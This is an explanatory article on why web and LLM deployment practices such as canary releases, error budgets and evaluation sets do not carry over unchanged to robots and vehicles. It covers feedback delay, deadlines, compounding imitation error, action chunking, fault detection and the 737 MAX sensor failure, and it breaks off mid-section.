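# Deploying AI in Physical Machines: Why Web and LLM Development Practice Does Not Carry Over Unchanged

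## What changes when software moves a machine?

Physical AI means AI systems that sense the physical world and act on it through a machine. Examples include self-driving taxis, robotic arms that sort goods in warehouses and four-legged robots that patrol oil refineries. *Physical AI*, by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), contrasts these systems with digital AI, which works directly on text, images, software and records. In the paper's example, a system may correctly explain how to pick up a glass but fail to estimate its mass, hold it steadily or detect that it has begun to slip.

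Developers of websites and, more recently, of applications built on large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) release early, watch what users do and fix what breaks. Companies are now putting similar models into robots and vehicles, and engineers disagree about how much of this practice they can keep.

### How a web product reaches its users

*Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's guide to running large online services, describes how software can build, test and deploy new code, such as the code that picks a product in answer to a search on a shopping site, with no manual steps in between. Each release should contain small, self-contained changes because engineers can undo them easily. A team that has automated this process may release twenty times a day, a practice called continuous deployment.

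Tests don't catch everything, because a test environment never quite matches the live service. Engineers therefore send the new version only a small share of the traffic at first, called the canary. The rest stays on the old version and serves as the control group. Software compares the two groups on measures such as the share of requests that fail and the time a page takes to load. If the canary does clearly worse, the engineers roll back to the old version. In Google's worked example, a bad release breaks 20% of the requests it handles. Because it receives only 5% of the traffic, it causes errors in 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% of all requests. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that their company, CloudKitchens, sends out more than 80% of its service releases this way. They expect demand for such checks to grow as AI writes more of the code.

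An A/B test splits traffic in the same way but compares how people behave with two working versions, for instance how many go on to buy. Monitoring continues after the release is complete because changes to a live system cause roughly 70% of outages, according to Google's *Introduction* to site reliability engineering, the company's name for this discipline.

The cycle depends on an error budget, which the same text describes. A team picks a target, such as 99.99% of requests succeeding. The remaining 0.01% is the budget, and the team may use it for anything, including risky launches. Google's *Embracing Risk* gives the example of a site with 2.5 million requests a day, whose budget is 250 failures a day. The reasoning is that users cannot tell 99.999% from perfection, because their own laptops and home networks fail more often than that. Google measured the background error rate of internet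 providers at between 0.01% and 1%. The team therefore expects some outages as a result of moving fast.

In the web method's founding texts, Google never proposed the error budget as a rule for brakes. It names pacemakers and anti-lock brakes, where software acts on a body or a vehicle, as exceptions to the rule that 100% is the wrong reliability target. It also treats safety-critical systems, meaning those whose failure can kill, injure or cause serious damage, as a separate case because their product definition typically sets how much risk is tolerable.

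### What the language-model tools add

An LLM complicates the cycle because the same input can produce different outputs, so a test that passes once may fail on the next run. An article from O'Reilly, the technical publisher, presents LLM development as the familiar loop run continuously: build, deploy, monitor, evaluate, iterate. "LLM-style tooling" here means the tools that support this loop. As an example of their use, suppose the shopping site adds an assistant that recommends products in conversation.

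The developers first steer the assistant with a prompt, a written instruction that they revise whenever the answers disappoint. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide by two practitioners who teach the subject, recommends storing prompts with the code, so that each wording has a version number and ships with the program that uses it. To find out whether a new wording helps, the team tests it on an evaluation set, a collection of tasks with fixed inputs and stated criteria for success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures and running each several times. Repeated runs matter where users expect consistency, because an assistant that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³).

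Plain code can check some parts of an answer, such as whether the recommended item is in stock. For tone or relevance, teams use a model judge, a second LLM that scores the answer against written criteria. They have to compare the judge's scores with human labels, and hamel.dev recommends 100 to 200 human-labelled examples for each type of failure. When a task fails, developers read the trace, the complete record of messages, tool calls and retrieved documents that led to the answer. Guardrails are checks that block an output before anyone sees it, for instance if it contains another customer's address. They typically have a few milliseconds to run. A coding agent, an LLM that writes, runs and debugs code, can make the changes to the site. Anthropic considers coding agents relatively easy to evaluate because developers can run the code and see whether the tests pass.

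Evaluation sets give false confidence if they do not resemble real use, and A/B tests need days or weeks of traffic. Monitoring shows how people really use the product, but as Anthropic notes, it catches problems only after they have reached users. Combining the methods lets one catch what another misses. This is reasonable for an online shop, where the problems that earlier tests miss reach a few customers, who see something odd.

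### From camera image to motor torque

Suppose a robot arm in the warehouse that fulfils the site's orders has to move a heavy box onto a pallet. Its sensors are cameras, which supply images, and encoders, which measure the joint angles. A model turns these measurements into intended movements, and a controller turns the movements into motor commands. The electric motors are the arm's actuators, the parts that turn commands into force or motion. They move the arm and the box, which together make up what engineers call the plant, the physical thing under control.

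The model is increasingly a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot motion commands. Developers start from a model trained on web images and text and train it further on robot data. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write the model's task as π(Aₜ | oₜ). The observation oₜ contains the camera images at time t, the instruction and the robot's state, such as its joint angles. Aₜ is a chunk of the next H actions, and π, the policy, is the learned rule that maps oₜ to Aₜ.

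Chunks of actions help because a large model runs only a few times a second, while the robot needs commands tens of times a second. In *ω-0* (2026), a model for humanoid robots, one pass through the network takes about 0.14 seconds and yields 25 actions. The robot carries out the first 8, then takes a new image for the next pass.

An action in the chunk is still only an intention, for example a target angle for the elbow. The controller pursues it in a faster control loop, the repeated cycle of measuring the plant, computing a command and applying it. In one simple and common design the computation is

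torque = Kp × (target angle − measured angle) − Kd × joint speed

where torque is turning force and Kp and Kd are constants that engineers tune. The further the joint lags behind its target, the harder the motor turns, and the second term damps the motion to limit overshoot. Motor electronics convert the torque figure into a current, the motor turns the joint, usually through gears, and the pads of the gripper press on the box. The encoders report new angles and the cycle starts again.

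As the Shanghai team explain, motor torque reaches a held object only through the points of contact, and friction limits what each contact can carry. Two flat pads that squeeze a box from opposite sides hold it up only if 2μN ≥ mg, where μ is the coefficient of friction, N the force of each pad, m the mass and g the acceleration of gravity. In an invented example with μ = 0.4, a 20 kg box needs at least 20 × 9.81 / 0.8 ≈ 245 newtons from each pad. A grip sized for a 12 kg box applies only 147 newtons, or 221 with a 50% safety margin, so the 20 kg box slips. Cameras give little warning of this because they show size and shape rather than weight. Touch or force sensors could reveal the slip as it starts, provided the control loop reacts in time.

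Commercial systems add layers to this chain. The warehouse system that preceded *Cortex 2.0* (2026) used one part to predict the next subtask and locate the relevant pixels, and another to generate the motion. Cortex 2.0 adds a model that predicts future outcomes, and the system uses these predictions to choose between plans before the arm moves.

### The wrong item and the dropped box

A shopping site can show a shopper the wrong item, and a robot can make the same sort of error by misjudging its grip on a box.

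A shopper who receives the wrong item loses some time and may have to post it back, and the shop may lose a sale. The falling box can break the foot of a worker who never chose to use the software. A canary is less help here. Putting the faulty grip on only 5% of the robots cuts the number of dropped boxes by a factor of twenty, as it did with failed requests, but each box that falls can do as much harm as before. An error budget has the same limitation because it counts all failures equally. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) calculates that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes daily. At the website's target of 99.99% it would make one a day, and whether that is tolerable depends on what the mistake does. Web engineers know a milder form of this problem. Google distinguishes a fault that hides profile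 pictures from one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger, and would take the whole service down for the second.

When a website shows the wrong item, rolling back the software corrects the page, and a refund settles most of the remaining problems. If a robot drops a box, a rollback restores the old grip for the next one but does not undo the drop. The Shanghai team gives the example of a laboratory robot, where restoring a software version does not unmix the wrong reagent. Retrying a command, which is routine on the web, is also risky. If the robot completes a transfer but the confirmation gets lost, repeating the command can double a dose or move a second object.

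A physical error can be easier to notice than a software error but leave less time to fix it. A web page that shows the wrong item still loads correctly, so the canary's count of failed requests stays flat, and the mistake may surface only through complaints or a long A/B test. The shop can still correct such a slow error before it has cost much. Anyone nearby sees a dropped box immediately, but the robot can save the box only between the first slip and the fall, which is too little time for an engineer to read a log. Some physical damage is also hidden, such as a cracked part inside a box that looks intact.

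Testing the shopping assistant again takes only a little computing time. Anthropic recommends running automated evaluations on each change and starting every trial from a clean environment, so that leftovers from the last trial do not distort the result. To test the grip again, a real arm has to lift the box, and then someone has to fetch it, check it for damage, put it back and stand clear. The pads also wear a little each time. Physical systems generally lack what the Shanghai team call "an exact, inexpensive reset mechanism". Simulation can replace these lifts to the extent that the simulated box slips when the real one would.

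### Two forms of the thesis

Differences like these have led some practitioners to conclude that web and LLM tools do not fit physical AI. A weaker version of this claim is that the tools fit only when they account for hardware, time and physical consequences. Tests must then include the machine or a faithful stand-in for it, treat a correct command that arrives too late as wrong, and base the score on what happened to the object the machine was handling.

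Dexterity, which makes warehouse robots, comes close to the strong form of the claim. It argues that shipping fast, iterating and patching does not work in physical AI because nobody can ship a half-built robot and expect to patch it in the field. The engineering firm Geisel Software similarly writes in *Physical AI* that "you can't just iterate in production". It prefers frameworks made for robots to adapted web or cloud frameworks, leaves low-level motor control to classical methods, and tells teams to add 30–40% to their most optimistic schedule for integration and safety validation.

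Yet neither Geisel Software nor Dexterity fully defends the strong form of the argument. Geisel Software also wants deployed machines to send back training data, along with production monitoring and a way to roll back changes, all of which are web practices under stricter conditions. Dexterity objects to the sale of unfinished products, which leaves open whether evaluation sets or traces could help finish them.

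The weak form has more explicit support. In *When code meets reality*, Lin (2025) tells web developers that their skills carry over further than they might think, though they give up some of the control and quick feedback they are used to. On a podcast page from SHI, a technology reseller, a computer-vision researcher at an autonomous-trucking startup rejects the move-fast approach for trucks, but the proposed answer is to automate validation rather than slow down. The Shanghai team take a similar position. They keep regression tests and versioned releases, but they count firmware and calibration as part of the release and also require physical trials.

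Others expect software methods to spread to machines largely unchanged. Smith (2026), in *Forget world models*, writing for an investment firm, observes that every company deploying robots is rebuilding the same operational software from scratch. Smith predicts that the next robotics giant will sell these companies DevOps, the joint automation of software development and operations. Viam's *why production ready infrastructure beats build it later in robotics* argues that robot companies need tools similar to percentage rollouts, A/B tests and feature flags (switches that turn a function on for chosen users), but grants that work on hardware can be slow and expensive. A speaker at a panel that Viam hosted said from experience that nobody knows in advance what will work on a robot, so speed comes from quick iteration. Viam sells this kind of infrastructure and employs Lin, so its confidence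 is weak evidence. SoTA Letters' *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed* makes the general argument, taken from the writer Ray Kurzweil, that a field speeds up as more of it becomes digital, where copying is almost free, and as its outputs help to make the next generation.

The models themselves are better evidence. Vision-language-action models are built on web-trained models, and Rachman and colleagues say general-purpose frontier models show an "astonishing ability" to run robots. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry to the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated housework. A policy trained for the purpose handled most of the tasks, but an agent built on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, handled 14. The agent had solved some tasks that the trained policy could not. When an LLM controls the robot, developers still have prompts and traces to work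 with.

That result comes from simulation, though, where a dropped box does no damage and the next attempt starts from an identical room. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much of a machine's behaviour developers can reproduce digitally. If a simulator lets the 20 kg box slip at 221 newtons, as the real one would, the shop's methods cover a large part of the problem. Otherwise, the team has to test every new version of the grip with the real arm and box.

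## Why can a late or slightly wrong command be dangerous?

A simulator that models the box's weight and friction correctly can still mislead developers if it leaves out delay. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) that in many simulated robot tests, the physics pauses while the model computes. A real box keeps moving. Once it slips from the gripper, it falls about 1 cm in 0.05 seconds and 44 cm in 0.3 seconds. Delay can also make a controller enlarge the error it is supposed to remove.

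### Feedback on old measurements

A control loop corrects errors by feedback, meaning that each command depends on the latest measurement. Take a gripper that is x centimetres from its target. A simple controller sets the gripper's speed in proportion to that distance and in the opposite direction:

x′(t) = −K x(t)

Here x′(t) is the rate at which the error changes, and K, the gain, is the strength of the correction. With K = 10 per second, an error of 1 cm produces a speed of 10 cm per second towards the target, and the gripper slows down as it gets closer. The error shrinks towards zero for any positive K, and shrinks faster for a larger K. A negative K would drive the gripper away from the target.

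Cameras, networks and computers all take time, however, so the command at time t rests on a measurement from τ seconds earlier:

x′(t) = −K x(t − τ)

K stays at 10 and τ is 0.3 seconds. The gripper starts 1 cm from the target. For the first 0.3 seconds the controller has only measurements from before the gripper moved, so it keeps commanding 10 cm per second. The gripper passes the target after 0.1 seconds and is 2 cm beyond it when the first new measurement takes effect. It reverses 2.5 cm past the target and swings back to about 5.6 cm on the original side, even though each command was correct for the measurement it was based on. With a delay of 0.05 seconds, the same controller overshoots by less than half a millimetre and settles.

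To find the border between the two cases, suppose the gripper keeps swinging at constant amplitude, so that x(t) = cos(ωt). The left side of the equation is then −ω sin(ωt) and the right side is −K cos(ωt − ωτ). Because cos(θ − π/2) = sin θ, the two sides agree at all times if ωτ = π/2 and ω = K. Steady swings therefore occur at Kτ = π/2, or about 1.57, when the delay lasts a quarter of a cycle. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) summarises the behaviour on either side of this border for K = 1, and measuring time in units of 1/K extends the result to any gain. While Kτ is at most 1/e (about 0.37), the error shrinks without overshoot. Between 1/e and π/2 it overshoots but settles, and above π/2 the swings grow without limit.

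A delay of 0.3 seconds thus limits the gain to about 5.2 per second, or 1.2 if the gripper must not overshoot. Cutting the delay to 0.05 seconds raises these limits to about 31 and 7.4. A real joint has inertia and its motor has limited force, so its limits on the gain differ, but the designer still has to choose between a shorter delay and a weaker correction.

Lowering the gain keeps the loop stable but does not reduce the distance a machine travels during the delay. If the brakes respond 0.3 seconds after the camera records an image, a car at 100 km/h travels about 8.3 metres in that time. With a delay of 0.05 seconds, it travels 1.4 metres.

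### Deadlines, jitter and the worst case

Engineers classify deadlines by what happens when the system misses one. Missing a hard deadline, such as one in an airliner's flight controls, counts as a failure of the whole system. A result that misses a firm deadline is worthless, but the system can tolerate an occasional miss, as when a camera image arrives after a newer one. A result that misses a soft deadline loses value the later it arrives, as with hotel bookings and shopping pages.

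One machine can have several kinds of deadline. Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview* describes how an outside computer exchanges commands and measurements with the company's robot arm 1,000 times a second. According to Facebook Research's *Troubleshooting* page for its robot software, the arm tolerates single late commands but stops after 20 late or missing ones in a row. Each command therefore has a firm deadline of one millisecond, and the arm stops after 20 milliseconds of missed deadlines. The usual causes are a slow processor or network. The first remedy on the page is to check that the computer runs a real-time kernel, an operating-system core designed to limit how long an urgent program waits for the processor. According to Franka Robotics' documentation, the arm also stops if two successive commands differ too much, so even a command that arrives on time can stop it.

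Web teams usually summarise response times by the median and a high percentile, such as the time within which 99% of pages load. These figures suit a service where each slow page delays one visitor, but they are much less informative about a control loop. At 1,000 commands a second, a loop that is on time 99.9% of the time still misses 3,600 deadlines an hour. Those misses would never stop the Franka arm if they were spread out evenly, but they would stop it 180 times if they came in bunches of 20, and the percentile would be the same in both cases.

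Some robot-learning papers report latency as web developers often do, with a mean and a percentile but no worst case. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) timed 100 runs of SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on a consumer graphics card. The mean was 405 milliseconds and the 95th percentile was 407.5. These figures are close together, but they omit the slowest run, which determines whether every run met a given deadline.

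Variation in delay from one cycle to the next, called jitter, matters for the same reason. In the gripper example, a gain of 10 is safe with a delay of 0.05 seconds but unstable if the delay rises to 0.3 seconds and stays there. Engineers can remove jitter by holding every command until a fixed moment, but then every command is as late as the slowest one they planned for.

Running the model on a remote computer can shorten or lengthen the typical delay, depending on the hardware and connection. Agouzoul lists estimates for π0, a robot model with about 3 billion parameters. It takes 52.6 milliseconds on a Jetson Thor, a computer small enough to mount on the robot, and 8.4 milliseconds on a data-centre chip reached over fast Wi-Fi. Over a 4G connection to a slow cloud service, it takes 273.4 milliseconds, which would cap the gain at 5.7 in the gripper example.

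A remote call removes the upper bound on the delay. When a wireless link loses a message, the sender can repeat it, which adds at least one more trip, or give up, and then the answer never comes. No positive gain K keeps Kτ below π/2 for every possible delay τ. Any function with a hard deadline therefore has to run on the machine itself, with a planned response for when no answer arrives.

### Small errors and unfamiliar states

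Even a command that arrives on time can be slightly wrong, and a small error can lead to larger ones. Many robot policies learn by imitation. People operate the robot by remote control, and training adjusts the policy until its actions match theirs on the recorded images. If such a policy stops the arm 2 cm to the left of where a person would have stopped it, the next camera image shows a view that isn't in the recordings. The next action is then likely to be worse and to take the robot further from the situations that were recorded. Engineers call this compounding error. A test on recorded images alone would miss it because the policy's actions don't affect which image comes next.

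Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad it can get. Let ε be the policy's error rate, the probability that it picks a different action from the expert in situations the expert visits. Let each step of the task cost between 0 and 1. Over T steps,

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J(π) is the expected total cost when the policy is in charge and J(π*) the cost when the expert is. The square has a simple origin. The policy has T chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε. In the worst case it never gets back on course and pays the full cost for the rest of the task, which can be up to T steps. With ε = 0.1%, independent mistakes would add up to 0.1 in a task of 100 steps. The bound allows 10, and doubling the task to 200 steps raises it to 40.

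The result is an upper limit, and many tasks stay well below it because a robot can often recover. But errors can build up in the way it describes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a model predicts a sequence from its own previous outputs. By the paper's formula, an error rate of 0.1% leads to about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps.

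The same paper introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation), a method for collecting corrective data. Developers first train a policy on the expert's recordings. They then let the policy act, ask the expert for the right action in each situation it reached, add the answers to the data and retrain. After several rounds, the data includes the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to.

This changes the bound to

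J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

where ε is now the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches. The new factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If one action can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. An arm that is 2 cm off course belongs to the first case and a dropped box to the second, so corrective data helps least with the mistakes that cannot be undone.

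The guarantee for DAgger also requires roughly as many rounds as the task has steps, unlimited data in each round, a strongly convex loss function, and a policy flexible enough to match the expert in all those situations. The method also requires letting a flawed policy act to find its mistakes. Ross and colleagues did this in two video games, a kart race and Super Mario Bros., where crashes cause no physical damage.

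Later theoretical papers differ on how much the expert's corrections help. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that in the worst case they do not improve on plain imitation, which matches the case where u is as large as T. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) argues that experiments in favour of DAgger typically do not isolate the effect of the loss function, so the gains may have causes other than the corrections. With the loss that developers commonly use for text, a longer task may not make imitation any worse.

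A model can reproduce an expert's next word exactly, but it can only approximate a joint angle. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that this error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the machine is stable by itself and the expert's behaviour is smooth and predictable. Their proof uses pairs of systems that look the same in recordings of the expert. Any smooth policy that imitates the expert well destabilises one of the two. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands at all eventually did better than every policy they had trained.

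That system is a deliberately hard case, and the theorem covers only simple policies. Simchowitz and colleagues found that executing several actions at a time, called action chunking, reduced the error, as did diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Recordings that cover a wide enough range of situations also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies action chunking and deliberately varied recordings as remedies for the same problem.

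Zeng and colleagues tested how much compounding error matters in practice by varying how many actions a simulated robot carried out between observations as it screwed a leg onto a table. With 100 demonstrations from a scripted expert, four actions worked best, a sign that errors were compounding. With 200 or more, observing after every action worked best, so compounding error in this task was mainly a problem of too little data. They also ran three rounds of a DAgger variant in which a person marks where each failed attempt began to go wrong and the expert corrects it from there. This fixed missed insertions and botched screwing, but policies that had learned from an expert with human-like pauses and hesitations still kept lining up the leg without ever inserting it.

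### Slow models above fast controllers

The fast controller beneath a robot's model is often a stack of three loops. The first three rows below show typical rates for these loops from *Robotic Demands to On Board Data Processing* (2019). The fourth row shows the rate at which π0 is meant to supply actions, and the fifth shows Agouzoul's timing of SmolVLA.

| Loop | Cycles per second | Time per cycle |
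|---|---|---|
| Motor current and speed | 20,000–100,000 | 0.01–0.05 ms |
| Joint position and torque | 500–10,000 | 0.1–2 ms |
| Position of the hand in space | 500–3,000 | 0.3–2 ms |
| Actions from the model | 50 | 20 ms |
| New chunk from SmolVLA | 2.5 | 405 ms |

The inner loops keep the arm on its commanded path between the model's outputs, so a slow model does not make the joints unstable, despite what the gripper example might suggest. Some designs also split the model itself into a large "System 2" that plans a few times a second and a small "System 1" that turns the plan into movements. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) note in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* that System 1 has to stay small and that the combination needs its own training procedure.

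Models bridge the remaining gap between the fourth row and the fifth by producing actions in chunks. This is necessary because one pass through the 7-billion-parameter model OpenVLA took at least 321 milliseconds, even after other researchers had optimised it for speed. Xiaomi's newer model takes 80 milliseconds on a high-end consumer graphics card, according to *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), which is still four times the 20 milliseconds between π0's actions. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) calls finishing a pass within a single control step "practically unattainable".

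The simplest way to use chunks is to carry one out, stop, and wait for the next. This makes the robot slow and jerky. It also works only if the robot can safely hold still, and a robot in the middle of a throw cannot. In asynchronous inference, the model instead computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. Suppose the model takes 120 milliseconds to compute a chunk and the robot takes an action every 20 milliseconds. When the new chunk arrives, its first six actions are out of date, so the robot skips them and starts at the seventh.

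Switching from one action chunk to the next can be dangerous. In an example from Black and colleagues, the old chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath. Jumping from one to the other makes the arm jerk violently, and averaging the two may send it into the obstacle.

Their method, real-time chunking, fills in a new chunk of actions much as software fills in the missing parts of a damaged photograph. It fixes the actions that the robot will certainly have carried out by the time the new chunk is ready, and the model generates the rest to match. The old plan's next actions also influence the new chunk, with less weight the later they come. They tested the method on a two-armed robot with tasks such as lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable, in 480 trials across all methods. With real-time chunking, adding 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay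 did not reduce the work done per minute. The stop-and-wait method slowed down steadily as the delay grew, and the averaging methods made the arms swing so hard that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

### What the faster designs leave open

Agouzoul's comparison of four methods on simulated tasks is less encouraging. On LIBERO, a set of tasks for a robot arm, SmolVLA with no special treatment of delay succeeded about 61% of the time when answers came instantly and 10–12% of the time with a delay of 20 control steps. Real-time chunking's success rate fell from about 75% to 20%. A 20-step delay is realistic, since at 50 actions a second it equals 0.4 seconds, almost exactly what SmolVLA needed on the consumer card. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026), which proposes a rival method, also found large losses at high latency on LIBERO.

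Differences between the studies can explain why the physical robots did so much better. Black and colleagues used a different model, and most of their tasks let the robot retry until time ran out. Agouzoul took the settings from the original papers without adjusting them. The results therefore do not contradict each other, but developers cannot assume that a method that tolerates 200 extra milliseconds of delay on one robot will tolerate it on another.

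The method that held up best in Agouzoul's test adds a small second network that adjusts each action using the latest camera image. It takes about 7 milliseconds per step, and success fell only from about 70% to 58%. Other methods predict what will have changed by the time the robot acts. *VLASH* (2025) adds the movements already under way to the robot's last known position, so the model plans from where the arm will be. It also did well in Agouzoul's test, but the test gave it the arm's true future position, which no real robot has. A robot can forecast its own movements this way, but not those of a person walking past. *FutureRTC* (2026) also predicts the camera observations, but it has to do so from old images, which may contain no sign of a person about to step into view.

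Taking new images more often would help, but Zeng and colleagues show that policies need a longer history to benefit from it. Policies usually receive only the last one or two images, which don't show, for instance, how long the robot has already paused. Carrying out a long chunk of actions without new images hides this weakness because the robot follows a single plan. When the policies received a longer history, taking images more often worked better. On two physical tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding paper into a tight bag, the best number of actions between images fell from eight to two, and success improved. But processing more images and choosing actions more often requires more computing power, and without it the original latency problem could get worse.

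None of these experiments establishes a worst case. Real-time chunking prepares for the longest of the last few delays, which is a sensible estimate, but the next delay could be longer. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* requires the fixed actions to last at least as long as the model's computation, so the arm runs out of instructions if the computation takes longer. Agouzoul held the delay constant in each test and used no physical robots. The experiments also measured completed tasks, not injuries or near misses. A 58% success rate does not show whether the failed attempts ended with the arm standing still or hitting something.

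The fast controller underneath does not correct an outdated plan either. It can hold an arm precisely on a path that the model chose before a worker reached across it. Small correction networks get newer images, but Zeng and colleagues note that these networks depend on the slow model's output and can usually make only local adjustments. The arm needs a new plan to move around the worker, and it needs a separate sensor that can stop it in time without waiting for the model.

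## What happens when a part fails, and why is stopping not always safe?

A separate sensor that can stop the arm protects the worker only if the sensor works and stopping does no harm, and neither is certain. Motors, gears, batteries and sensors wear out or break. The software can detect these failures only from its measurements, which may look normal or suggest the wrong cause.

### What the measurements show

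The table lists common faults in a motor-driven joint, such as the elbow of the warehouse arm.

| Fault | What the software receives | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation: the motor is at its maximum torque | An error that shrinks too slowly or not at all | Lags or stands still, and may overshoot later |
| Backlash: play between gear teeth | Movement at the motor's encoder | The joint waits until the teeth meet, then jerks |
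| Friction | No movement after small commands | Sticks, then breaks loose and goes too far |
| Overheating | A rising temperature, then a lower torque limit | Sags under loads it lifted earlier |
| Low supply voltage | Lower speeds than expected, or a restart | Slows down, or loses control in mid-movement |
| Jammed actuator | High current and a constant error | Stands still and heats up |
| Runaway actuator | Movement without a matching command | Keeps moving |
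| Biased sensor | Plausible readings, all off by the same amount | Settles in the wrong place |
| Frozen sensor | The same reading again and again | Keeps correcting an error that is gone |
| Wear | Slightly more current each month for the same movement | Becomes less accurate until something breaks |

Feedback corrects many disturbances, but if a position sensor is biased, the controller moves the machine to the wrong position. If an encoder reads 2° too high, the controller brings the measured error to zero and holds the joint 2° too low. An encoder whose reading freezes 3° below the target is worse, because the motor keeps pushing upwards after the arm has passed the target.

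Heat and low voltage change what the same command achieves. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so 20% more torque produces 44% more heat. As the motor heats up, its electronics lower the current limit to protect it, and an arm that lifted 20 kg boxes all morning may sag under one in the afternoon. Low voltage mainly reduces a motor's top speed, by about a sixth when the battery drops from 48 to 40 volts. A deeper dip, when several joints accelerate at once, can restart the computer.

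### A motor at its limit

The simple controller described earlier computes torque from the present error and the joint's speed. Under a steady load it never quite reaches the target, because it needs some error to produce the torque that holds the load. Engineers therefore add an integral term, which sums the error over time:

torque = Kp × error + Ki × accumulated error − Kd × joint speed

In an invented example, an arm pushes a box sideways along a shelf, and the box catches on a raised strip when the joint is 5° short of its target. Kp is 4 newton-metres per degree and Ki is 4 newton-metres per degree for each second. The motor delivers at most 40 newton-metres. For simplicity, the joint has enough drag to need no damping term and turns at 1° per second for each newton-metre of torque.

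| Moment | Error | Torque requested | Torque delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The box catches | 5° | 20 | 20 |
| 1 second later | 5° | 40 | 40 |
| 5 seconds after catching, the box comes free | 5° | 120 | 40 |
| The arm passes its target | 0° | 101 | 40 |
| 0.33 seconds after the target | −13° | 40 | 40 |
| 0.63 seconds after the target | −18° | 0 | 0 |

After the first second the motor is already at full torque, but the accumulated error keeps growing. Engineers call this integrator wind-up. When the box comes free, the accumulated error is so large that the motor is still pushing at full torque as the arm passes the target. The accumulated error shrinks only while the current error is negative, so the arm has to overshoot to reduce it. On an arm 0.8 metres long, an overshoot of 18° moves the hand about 25 cm past the target. If the box had stuck for ten seconds, the overshoot would have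 been 33°.

The usual remedy is to stop adding up the error while the motor is at its limit. In this example, this cuts the overshoot from 18° to 4°. It works only if the software uses the motor's true limit, which falls when the motor gets hot.

### Detecting a fault

Developers can detect a fault by comparing the machine's measured behaviour with a model's prediction. In the example, 40 newton-metres should turn the joint at 40° per second, but the measured speed is zero. The difference, called the residual, shows that something is wrong but not what, because a caught box, a jammed gear and a frozen encoder would all produce the same number. Slow wear can escape this check if developers keep refitting the model to recent data, because the model then learns to predict the behaviour of the worn machine.

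Extra sensors help narrow down the cause. Two sensors can reveal a disagreement, and three allow a majority vote, though the vote can be wrong if two share a fault such as ice or a bad calibration. For the computer, engineers use a watchdog timer, a separate clock that the program must reset at regular intervals. If the program hangs, the clock runs out and triggers a planned response. The Franka arm's rule of stopping after 20 missed commands works similarly. A watchdog does not catch a program that resets the clock on time but computes wrong results.

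Every residual needs a threshold, because sensor noise makes even a healthy machine's readings deviate from its model. If the noise follows a bell curve and the software checks 1,000 times a second, an alarm set at three standard deviations goes off on 0.27% of healthy readings, or 2.7 times a second. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations cuts false alarms to about one every half hour. But a fault that shifts the readings by two standard deviations then takes about 0.7 seconds to trigger the alarm, instead of 0.006 seconds. Smaller faults take far longer.

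Requiring three alarms in a row at the lower threshold reduces false alarms to about one every 14 hours and detects the same fault sooner, in about 0.3 seconds. This assumes each reading's noise is independent of the last. Real noise often comes in bursts, which makes the gain smaller, so engineers also create faults on purpose, usually on a test rig, to see which ones the detector misses.

### Retry, restart and failover

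Web services handle many faults by resending failed requests, restarting programs that hang, and switching from a failed server to a spare one (failover). Resending a request is harmless if the request is idempotent, meaning that carrying it out twice has the same effect as carrying it out once, as with setting a delivery address. Telling a robot to turn a joint to 40° may have a different effect the second time, even though the target angle is the same, because the first attempt may have heated the motor or made the robot drop the box it was holding.

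A restart clears the program's memory but leaves the arm where it was. Suppose the integral term was supplying 30 newton-metres to hold up a box. The restarted controller begins with the integral at zero, so with the gains given above, the arm sags by about 5.5° before the integral builds up again. This figure excludes the restart itself, when the arm falls freely unless a brake holds it.

Failover also works for computers in machines, provided the spare has an up-to-date copy of the data. But a spare computer cannot replace a stripped gear, and two computers that read the same faulty sensor will produce the same error.

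### One sensor on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) used only one at a time. MCAS was conventional control software with no learned model. When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and this angle became too steep, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

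Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account, the left sensor read about 21° higher than the right one from the take-off roll onwards. A repair shop had most likely miscalibrated the left sensor. MCAS used that sensor on this flight, so it responded to a steep angle that did not exist.

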